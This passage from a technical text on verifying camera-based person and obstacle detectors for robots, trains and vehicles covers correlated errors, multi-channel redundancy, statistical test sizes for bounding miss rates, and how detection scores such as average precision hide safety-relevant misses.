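Kurzidem and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer research institute IKS, had the same difficulty with their robot-arm detector, which missed about 25% of the people in a hard set of 2,520 test images. They needed performance level b, which they took to mean fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They therefore multiplied the miss rate, 0.2518, by itself until the result fell below 0.00001. Eight images give 0.000016 and nine give 0.000004, so they chose nine, provided that the images are independent.

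Even if the images are independent, whether nine are enough to meet an hourly limit depends on how often workers approach the arm. If they approach it twice an hour, and each approach provides nine images, the detector misses 0.8 approaches per 100,000 hours and meets the limit. At ten approaches an hour, it misses about 4 in the same period and exceeds the limit. If someone works beside the arm all day and the camera takes ten images a second (an assumed rate), an hour contains 4,000 sets of nine. The detector would then miss the worker throughout a whole set about once every 60 hours. Many of those misses would do no harm, but the calculation must include an estimate of how many would cause harm.

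The rule can also cause needless stops, because a false alarm in any one of the nine images stops the arm. If 1% of images contained a false alarm, independently of each other, about 9% of sets would cause a needless stop. Nine images also take 0.9 seconds at the assumed rate. In that time, a worker walking at the speed given in the operating conditions covers about 1.4 metres, and a hand moving at the limit of 2 metres a second covers 1.8 metres.

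The independence condition is the larger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues explain that it means the detector makes no systematic errors, but hidden bodies, unusual poses and unfamiliar clothing all cause such errors. The condition therefore fails for the people the detector is most likely to miss. For instance, most training images show people standing or walking, so the detector may miss someone in all nine images if they are crouching or lying on the floor.

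The researchers propose a different remedy for each cause. Three ceiling cameras view the arm from different angles, so a box that hides a worker from one may not hide them from another. They add a motion detector based on conventional image processing to find workers in unusual poses, and suggest more varied training images to handle unfamiliar clothing. These measures address the causes directly and should help more than further images from the same camera, but the team had not yet evaluated them. The motion detector also won't find a worker who has collapsed and is lying still.

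### What a shared cause does to repeated images

A simple model shows how much damage such errors do. In a share c of encounters, something makes the detector miss the person in every image. In the remaining encounters each image is a miss with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of missing the person in all n images is then:

P(all missed) = c + (1 − c) × r^n

Every row of the table below uses the Fraunhofer detector's average miss rate of 25% per image. The rows differ only in the share of encounters with a lasting cause.

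| Encounters with a lasting cause | Person missed in all 9 images | Person missed in all 18 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

A per-image score doesn't distinguish these rows. If only one worker in 100 is crouching or covered in a way that makes the detector miss them, the true miss rate is about 2,500 times the figure calculated by assuming the images are independent. Doubling the number of images makes almost no difference.

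Voting has the same weakness. Si and colleagues calculate that requiring detections in two of three independent images raises a detector's score from 90.2% to 97.3%. The arithmetic is right, but if half of the misses come from a cause that persists across all three images, the result is only 94.4%. The 90.2% is also an average precision, not the chance of finding a person in one image.

For the pavement robot, lasting causes of misses must affect fewer than 1 in 20,000 hazardous encounters, however many images the camera takes. If the detector always misses people in rain capes, and more than 1 in 20,000 hazardous encounters involves such a person, no confirmation rule can bring the robot within this limit. Search drones are even more prone to this error. A drone that hovers for a minute over a casualty under a tree can collect hundreds of images, all with the same branches in the way. Flying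 to another side of the tree or using a thermal camera could provide more independent evidence.

### Independent channels in railway obstacle detection

Railway engineers have tried to overcome the limits of a single detector by combining several channels, each with its own camera and software. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), level 3 allows between one hazard per 100 million hours and one per 10 million hours, and level 4, the strictest, allows a tenth of that. The paper argues that AI models, which typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99%, fall short of such rates. That may well be true of most single detectors, but this again compares a share of correct results with an hourly rate. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles would satisfy level 3 if it encountered one obstacle every million hours, but not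 if it encountered one every day.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, include the number of encounters. They consider unstaffed freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h and set a limit of 1 missed obstacle in 10 million hours. They justify safety integrity level 3 by arguing that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

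The fault tree starts with the system reporting a clear track when an obstacle is present. Of the system's two channels, one uses a neural network and the other can use conventional image processing. A voter combines their results and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. One branch of the tree covers cases in which the channels disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly. The other covers cases in which both channels fail at once, because of their cameras or the software that interprets the images.

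The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours. If the channels are independent, the probability that both miss the same obstacle is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The original study gave a rate of 6 in 100,000 per hour for this two-channel module, which doesn't match its inputs. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, revised the rate to 13 in 100,000 per hour, which fits the inputs, though both figures are far above the limit.

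Both studies therefore combine three modules, and the train brakes unless all three classify the track as clear. The rate of missed obstacles becomes 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 in 10 billion per hour, which is nearly 300 times below the limit. With two modules, the rate would be about twice the limit. The drawback of using three is that a false alarm in any one of them can stop the train.

The favourable result depends on six channels missing obstacles independently. Separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring make equipment faults unlikely to affect several channels together. For the software, Gleirscher and colleagues propose using an algorithm to identify the pixels on which each channel's result depends. A chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical relationship, then compares two channels' sets of pixels over many images. If the sets are related, the engineers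 retrain the network or change its structure.

This is useful for finding channels that work in much the same way, but it doesn't establish that their misses are independent, as the calculation requires. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark obstacle on a dark track. Counting the obstacles that both miss would be a more direct test. If two channels are independent and each misses 4% of obstacles, a set of 10,000 obstacle images should contain about 16 joint misses, and 100 would be clear evidence of a shared cause. This check is impractical for all six channels together, since it would take about 240 million images to expect a single joint miss.

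Both studies identify weather as a remaining common cause of failure. They assume that a camera will detect when fog has removed all shapes from its images, or when snow has turned them into noise, and will report a fault that stops the train. That is plausible for dense fog, but thin fog or low sun might reduce the contrast enough to hide an obstacle without making the image look faulty. At two obstacles a day, the limit allows all six channels to fail together on only about 1 obstacle in 830,000. If thin fog or low sun made them do so on 1 in 100, the rate of missed obstacles would be more than 8,000 times the limit.

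Peleska and colleagues had railway industry experts confirm that their input values were plausible. They note that EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against errors that networks learn from imperfect data. They therefore rely on UL 4600 and ISO 21448 to account for these errors. Under those standards, a developer can argue that using two networks protects against such errors, but still has to show that the networks' errors are independent.

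Running a real detector avoids having to assume its error rates. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) did this for a simulated train that had to stop at signals, whereas an earlier study had used fixed error probabilities. The researchers added a checker that had to certify each detection. They also added a safety shield, a layer of rules that blocks unsafe actions, and gave it the signals' locations. Dangerous situations remained likely, partly because the detector missed signals in ways that the shield did not catch. The checker also rejected some correct detections. The detector was the researchers' own and far from perfect, so the result is weak evidence of how well a better one would do. It does show that a second layer can leave the first layer's misses uncorrected, so the combined system needs its own test.

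## How many trials it takes to bound a failure rate

The pavement robot can miss at most one person in 20,000 hazardous encounters without exceeding its tolerable rate of harm. No test can measure the true miss rate exactly, but testers can compute an upper confidence bound, a value that falls below the true rate in only a stated share of repeated tests, usually 5%. The detector passes if this bound is no higher than one in 20,000.

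### Tests without a miss

If a detector's true miss rate per encounter is p and encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, that chance is still 37% after 1,000 encounters, so 1,000 encounters without a miss are only weak evidence that the miss rate is below 0.001. The chance drops just below 5% after 2,995 encounters, and it is lower still for detectors with higher miss rates. Testers who see no misses in 2,995 encounters can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.001.

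For a confidence level C, the number of encounters is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 59,914 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A run of n encounters without a miss supports a claimed miss rate of no more than about 3/n. At two hazardous encounters an hour, the pavement robot would take 30,000 hours to collect the 60,000 encounters it needs. Twenty robots working ten hours a day would take five months, and nobody could change the software during that time.

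The number of trials needed depends heavily on the confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 encounters without a miss at 99% confidence, but only 693 at 50%. Carmakers sometimes use the 50% level for components, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND.

### Tests with some misses

A test that allows no misses is the shortest, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit of 0.001, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss.

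A longer test can tolerate a few. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of p at which k or fewer misses in n encounters would have a probability of just 5%:

sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

With k = 0, the equation reduces to the formula for a test with no misses. All the tests below support a miss rate of at most 0.001 at 95% confidence.

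| Misses allowed | Encounters | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.0005 | Chance of passing if it is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 16,959 | 77% | Nearly 100% |

Manufacturers can buy a better chance of passing either with more encounters or with a detector that beats the limit by a wide margin.

Testers have to choose the row before the test begins. A team might plan for 2,995 encounters, see one miss and continue to 4,742, then see another and continue to the 6,294 required for two misses. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.001 would pass at one of these three stages about 9% of the time, almost double the stated 5%, even though each stage looks like a valid test.

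The 5% is the chance that a detector right at the limit passes. Many people misread it as the chance that a detector which has passed is unsafe. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two can differ greatly. Suppose 100 sensors are tested and only 20 meet the limit. If half of the good ones and 5% of the 80 bad ones pass, the test accepts 10 good sensors and 4 bad ones. So 4 of the 14 accepted sensors, nearly 30%, don't meet the limit. The calculation assumes that the bad sensors are only slightly over the limit, since much worse ones would rarely pass.

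### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its true value. It holds for any distribution, as long as the measurements stay within a fixed range. For measurements between 0 and 1, a tolerance ε and a chance δ of straying further than that, the required number is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai uses this formula to size the test for the aircraft sign detector. The detector is allowed to miss 10% of the test images, and it would reach the safety limit at 12.4%. Pai takes half of this gap, 0.012, as the tolerance and sets δ at 0.001, which gives 26,393 independent images. This number isn't comparable with the 95% figures above, because they correspond to a δ of 0.05. With that δ, the formula gives 12,809 images.

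Pai calls the result a pessimistic worst case and suggests the normal approximation to the binomial as one alternative. That approximation needs about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and δ. The gap widens at low miss rates. To support a miss rate of 0.001 after a test with no misses, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million encounters, 500 times as many as the binomial formula, because it doesn't account for how little the counts of rare events vary. Counts of hits and misses are binomial if the trials are independent, so there is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for them. It is more useful for quantities such as box overlap, which lies between 0 and 1 but has no known distribution.

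### Why images from one encounter are not separate trials

All these formulas require independent trials, which successive images of one person are not. Suppose that a robot records 30 images in each of 1,000 encounters, or 30,000 in all. Statisticians describe the dependence between images with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the images in an encounter are unrelated and 1 if they are all hits or all misses. For N images in groups of m, the effective number of independent images is:

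N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2, so the 30,000 images count as about 1,240 independent ones. If the detector misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 in 410 per image, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent images would give.

The formula describes the precision of an average, so using it in a zero-failure bound is an approximation. A test with no misses also provides no data for estimating ρ, so the tester has to take a value from earlier tests. Counting encounters instead of images avoids both problems. A thousand encounters without a miss support an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate per encounter, however correlated the images within each encounter are.

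Encounters can be correlated too. A hundred volunteers who each walk past a robot 30 times provide 3,000 encounters, but each volunteer has the same height, gait and coat every time. If the correlation between one volunteer's encounters is 0.3, the 3,000 are equivalent to about 310 independent encounters, and a test with no misses supports an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate instead of 0.1%. Weather also makes errors correlated. Berk and colleagues distinguish two effects in car sensors. A gust of rain or a low sun causes a run of errors over a few seconds, whereas the general weather changes the error rate for minutes or hours. They conclude that the plain binomial and Poisson models don't hold for successive sensor readings. Ten trials on each of 30 days, with different people, provide far more information than 300 trials on one afternoon.

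### Rare conditions and the floor from untested ones

A test can bound the overall miss rate and still leave the miss rate in one condition almost unknown. If 50 of the 2,995 clean encounters took place at night, the overall bound is 0.1%, but the miss rate at night could be as high as 5.8%, since 0.942^50 is about 0.05. A robot that works mainly after dark could therefore be far outside its limit.

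To get an overall bound that reflects actual use, the tester bounds each class separately and weights it by its share of encounters in use. Here is an invented example for a robot that has never met anyone in snow:

| Class | Share of encounters in use | Clean test encounters | Upper bound in class | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.033% |
| Night | 9.9% | 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.036% |
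| Snow | 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 0.100% |

The total is 0.17%. The day and night bounds each use 97.5% confidence, so that both hold with at least 95% confidence. Snow contributes more than day and night combined, because the tester has run no trials in snow and can't exclude a miss rate of 100% there. Millions more encounters by day and at night would not bring the total below 0.1%, which is 20 times the pavement robot's limit.

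Fixing this can take only a few hundred trials. If testers stage 299 encounters in snow and the robot detects everyone, the bound on the failure rate for that class falls to 1%, and its contribution to the overall bound falls to 1 in 100,000. A rare class needs fewer trials than a common one because its weight is small. Testers have to seek out snow, though, since collecting 299 such encounters in ordinary operation would take about 299,000 encounters in total. Alternatively, the operator could keep the robot indoors when it snows.

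That works for conditions somebody has thought of. The zero-failure bound can also be used to estimate how often other conditions occur. Observers can log real encounters and check whether each one belongs to a tested class. If all of 3,000 do, then at 95% confidence no more than about 0.1% of encounters fall outside the tested classes. Lowering this bound to 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 such encounters, though a person with a camera could record them without a robot.

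Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turned the class-by-class approach into a method that updates as evidence arrives. They divide the operating conditions into situations such as "rain, low wind, night" and keep a separate estimate for each, with a measure of its uncertainty. This measure is 1 when there are no data and, with the method's usual setting for a yes-or-no outcome, falls to 2/52, or about 0.04, after 50 observations. If the system can't identify which situation it was in, the method divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probability. It then weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. The researchers apply the method to a detector trained on street images, and argue that a single pooled failure rate hides weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the data.

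Their overall figure is an expected failure rate, however, not a worst-case bound. If the method starts from an even chance of failure, 50 clean encounters give an expected rate of 1.9%, well below the 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% for the same encounters. An untested situation then counts as failing half the time, whereas a worst-case bound would count it as always failing. The number of trials also grows quickly, since six conditions with three values each produce 729 situations, and 299 trials in each would come to almost 218,000. Whoever defines the situations has to merge most of them and then justify, for example, treating all night encounters alike even though only some streets are lit.

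### The limits of proof by testing

Very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With one copy of the system, the first failure would take 10 billion hours on average, or 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years.

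Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from one program whose failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs, and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They add that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. This risk is especially serious for a neural network, because the usual fix is retraining, which can change its response to every image.

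Littlewood and Strigini also model an observer who knows only that a system has run for time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that the system survives a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. The system would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of surviving another billion. They also warn that the test has to resemble actual use, and that nobody knows how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another.

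Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to bound their death rate. The US has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to bound the injury rate.

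A pavement robot's allowance for missed people, 1 injury in 100,000 hours, falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate, and testing it on 60,000 encounters is expensive but feasible. Testing is easier mainly because only some moments are hazardous. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. They doubt that many real-time systems are like this, and point out that somebody must also check whether each answer is right. For a person detector, the slow part is finding new people in new places, since running the detector on a stored image takes a fraction of a second.

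In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and cheap computing has moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides whether a result is correct, which for detectors is usually a human labeller. If labellers overlook one person in 10,000, the test never counts the detector's misses among those people, so the test alone can't support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 20,000.

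### Bayesian methods

One reply to these arguments is that assessors never start from complete ignorance. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025, a researcher objected to Kalra and Paddock's approach, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. On this view, it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

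Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. A whole distribution is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the detector meets its design target. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim about the failure rate.

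Take the pavement robot again, and suppose that the assessor is 90% confident, from the design and earlier tests, that its miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The claim to establish is a rate of at most 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence. In the worst case consistent with this, the miss rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability 0.9, and a hair above 1 in 20,000 with probability 0.1. After n clean encounters, the confidence in the claim is:

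0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.00005)^n]

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 18,700 encounters, less than a third of the 59,914 needed without a prior. But if the assessor starts with 50% confidence, it takes about 73,600 encounters, more than without a prior. The method saves testing only for an assessor who was nearly convinced already. This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini, who found that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing must believe it has that chance before testing begins.

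A single miss can eliminate the saving. After a miss, the worst case also depends on the lowest miss rate the assessor considers possible, because a nearly perfect detector would hardly ever miss. If that lowest rate is 1 in a million, the robot with 90% initial confidence needs about 95,000 encounters in total, practically the same number as the exact binomial bound requires for one miss.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when records show that a failure occurred but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. In its example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence in a safety monitor, reaches 95% after a long run without failures, and then sees one failure. If the failure's type isn't recorded, a further clean run of finite length restores the 95%. If the type is recorded,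 confidence can drop to zero and never recover. This can happen because the assessor has assumed only that the monitor's total failure rate can't be below some tiny value. A good monitor might therefore never make this type of error, in which case a single such error shows that the monitor isn't good.

Less detailed records can therefore produce a more favourable verdict, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Salako and Muhammad show that recovery is possible with detailed records if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. For acceptance tests, this is a reason to log misses and false alarms separately and to settle the prior assumptions about both before the first trial.

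Their analysis assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and that results are independent, which they concede is only approximately true. It doesn't cover a robot that is tested in one city and is then used in another. A prior can't show that performance carries over to the second city unless it rests on evidence beyond the test results, such as trials of a similar detector in several cities.

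### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction takes a different route. It uses a set of labelled examples to adjust a model's output so that errors occur at no more than a chosen average rate. It needs no prior and no assumption about how the network works. For a person detector, it can set the threshold. To miss at most 1% of people, the procedure is as follows:

1. The testers collect 999 encounters that played no part in training. For each one, they record the highest threshold at which the machine would still have confirmed the person in time. This is the encounter's score.
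2. They sort the scores and set the threshold equal to the tenth lowest. The machine would then miss nine of the 999 people.
3. The machine meets a new person. If this encounter comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking.
4. The machine misses the person only if the score takes one of the ten lowest places, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

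The third step requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the encounters carries no information. Thirty images of one pedestrian aren't exchangeable with images of a stranger, so testers must again count encounters rather than images. With n encounters and an allowed miss rate α, the testers use the score in place α × (n + 1), rounded down. The place must be at least 1, so a limit of 1 in 20,000 requires at least 19,999 encounters.

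Lowering the threshold helps only if the detector gives the person some score. If it draws no box around ten or more of the 999 people, the tenth-lowest score is "no box", and no threshold achieves 1%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, which may become so frequent at the new threshold that the robot hardly moves.

Engineers can use the same ranking to widen boxes. They measure how far each true box extends beyond the detector's box, then add a margin large enough for the chosen share of people. They can measure this only for people the detector found, so the guarantee doesn't cover people it missed.

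The 1% is an average over repeated selections of the 999 encounters, and an unlucky selection gives a threshold that is too high. The true miss rate is above 1% in about 46% of selections and above about 1.6% in 5% of them. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the 1% limit has to use the fifth-lowest score, which follows from the exact binomial bound. Conformal prediction is closely related to that bound and doesn't reduce the number of encounters needed for a given confidence.

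The guarantee also averages over people. If 1% of pedestrians wear rain capes, a machine can miss all of them and still meet the guarantee, provided it finds everyone else. Setting a separate threshold for each class solves this for the classes testers have defined, but each class needs at least 99 encounters for a 1% limit. The machine must also recognise which class applies before it has detected the person, which is easy when the class is night-time encounters but hard when it is people in rain capes.

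Exchangeability fails in a new street because its encounters don't come from the same source as the 999. Testers can restore it by treating streets, rather than encounters, as the unit. For each of 19 streets, they find the highest threshold at which the measured miss rate stays within the limit, then use the lowest of those 19 thresholds. A twentieth street chosen the same way then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the limit in a test of the same size. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100 would take 99 streets.

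## How detections are scored

Testers have to agree on what counts as a miss before they can count misses. Developers usually report average precision, a single number that summarises how well a detector ranks its boxes. An assessor needs to know how they calculated it and what it leaves out.

### Average precision, step by step

The calculation starts by sorting the boxes by confidence score. Take again the image with five people and six boxes, four of them correct.

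| Rank | Score | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | Correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.61 | Correct | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.52 | Wrong | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.34 | Correct | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.29 | Wrong | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.8 | 0 |

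Each row lowers the threshold by one box. Average precision is the sum of the contributions, here 0.76:

AP = sum, over all rows n, of (R_n − R_(n−1)) × P_n

where R is recall and P is precision. The fifth person has no box and adds nothing. If the wrong box in row 4 had scored 0.99, it would have come first and lowered the precision at the first three correct boxes to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75, and average precision would have been 0.54. A machine with a threshold of 0.25 would receive the same six boxes either way.

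Scoring programs differ in the details of how they calculate average precision. Some smooth the precision values first, and the nuScenes program, written for a large collection of street recordings, ignores precision and recall below 0.1. Average precision figures from different programs are therefore hard to compare.

Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over several classes of object, and often over several overlap thresholds too. Orkushpayev, Sapakova and colleagues, in *Data-driven optimization of YOLOv8n for drone search missions*, use two common versions. One requires an overlap of at least 0.5, and the other averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A box with an overlap of 0.67 is a hit at four of those ten thresholds. At the other six, it is a false alarm and the person counts as missed.

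Averaging over classes can hide poor results for people. In *Towards Active Vision with UAVs in Marine Search and Rescue*, Li, Taipalmaa and colleagues labelled 2,454 people in drone images of a Finnish lake, along with 238 other objects, mostly birds. Their mean average precision gives the two classes equal weight.

### Log-average miss rate

Researchers who work on pedestrian detection often prefer the log-average miss rate. They lower the threshold in steps and plot the miss rate against the number of false alarms per image. They then read off the miss rate at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and take the geometric mean:

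log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

A lower score is better. In a simplified example with three points, miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10% give a score of 20%. If the third falls to 1.25%, the score halves to 10%, although the detector is no better at the two stricter settings.

The score's range of false alarm rates also suits many machines poorly. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so even 0.01 false alarms per image means 360 an hour. A confirmation rule would remove many of them, but the threshold a pavement robot needs may still lie outside the range the score covers.

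### What these scores hide

Suppose that two detectors each miss 10 of the same 100 people.

| Distance from the machine | People | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 40 m | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| From stopping distance to 40 m | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Within stopping distance | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Detectors A and B both have a recall of 0.90. If their correct and wrong boxes also come in the same order when ranked by confidence, they have the same average precision and the same log-average miss rate. Detector A will get many more images of the people it missed before the machine reaches them. Detector B misses half of the people nearest the machine, and by then there is no time left to correct the mistake.

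Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) argue in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* that average precision conceals dangerous errors because it doesn't account for whether an object is on a collision course. *EPSM* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a junction and its detector misses another car that is about to hit it from the left. A safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 images, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

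Defenders of average precision usually reply that it was never meant to show whether a detector is safe. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) says that researchers use such scores because they aren't tied to one task and allow comparisons across benchmarks, but that they don't show whether detection is good enough for driving. Average precision also lets developers compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold. *EPSM* itself reports that performance and safety scores are strongly correlated in most scenarios. Average precision is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist models, as long as the acceptance test uses a measure more closely related to harm.

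### Encounters, distances and gaps

The most direct measure is the number of misses per encounter, which can differ greatly from the miss rate per image. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that looks for other aircraft from a drone. Its recall per image was 0.46 to 0.48, but it detected 95 to 96% of encounters. Conversely, a detector with a low miss rate per image can still miss entire encounters if it misses the same people in every image.

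Testers should also record the distance at which the machine confirms each person. Dividing that distance by the closing speed gives the time left before the machine reaches the person. The pavement robot has to respond by the time it is 2.27 metres from a person. If it confirms nine people at 4.3 metres and a tenth at 1.3 metres, the mean is 4 metres, well above 2.27, but the robot can't stop as intended for the tenth person. The criterion should therefore state what share of people the robot must confirm before it comes within 2.27 metres of them.

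Confirming a detection earlier usually produces more false alarms. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) plots mean detection distance against false alarms per hour for confirmation rules of different lengths. In its head-on encounters, the shortest rule with no false alarms required the aircraft to be present in 31 successive images. The study then gives the detection distance for each encounter, which is more useful to an assessor than the mean.

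The longest gap is the longest run of images in which the detector misses a person who is in view. If a detector misses 10 of 30 images, the longest gap is one image when it misses every third one, but ten images when the misses are consecutive. At ten images a second, a ten-image gap lasts one second, during which the robot travels 2.2 metres. Gaps can be much longer in practice. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector using cameras and lidar that missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds.

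### Scores weighted by danger

Ordinary test sets contain few complete encounters with a risk of collision, so researchers have also tried weighting each object by how dangerous it would be to miss. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes measures based on time, distance and the positions an object could reach. Measures based on reachable positions suit people better, because a child standing still on the kerb could be in the road two seconds later, and a time to collision calculated from current speeds does not reflect that risk.

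Ceccarelli and Montecchi combine three weights. Each has the form

κ = max(0, 1 − (x/Z)²)

where x is the object's distance (κ_d), the closest distance at which it will pass if nothing changes course (κ_r), or the time until it does so (κ_t). Z is the limit beyond which the weight is zero. The overall weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d) × (1 − κ_r) × (1 − κ_t)

With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, an object 18 metres away that is moving off has a weight of 0.19. If it is going to pass within 5 metres in 4 seconds, its weight is 0.99. The weights then replace the counts in recall:

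safety-weighted recall = (sum of κ′ over detected objects) / (sum of κ over all objects)

Here κ is the true weight, and κ′ is the weight calculated from the detector's estimates of position and speed. Using κ′ can raise the score when the detector overestimates an object's weight. For example, if two objects have true weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the detector gives the first a weight of 0.8 and misses the second, the score is 0.8/0.8, which is perfect. An acceptance test should therefore use the true weights throughout.

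Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight precision in a similar way and combine the two into a critical average precision. They ranked nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a box had to lie within 0.5 metres of the true position, and in 1,425 when it had to lie within 4 metres.

The changes behind those counts can be small. In one example, chosen from the rankings that changed the most, three pairs of neighbouring detectors swapped places, and no pair was more than 0.004 apart in average precision. The best detector fell to second, and the two that used only cameras stayed far behind the other seven. This supports using average precision to draw up a shortlist, at least for cars.

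*Risk Ranked Recall* avoids weights altogether. In it, Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021) sort objects into three ranks and calculate recall for each:

recall for rank k = (detected objects of rank k) / (all objects of rank k)

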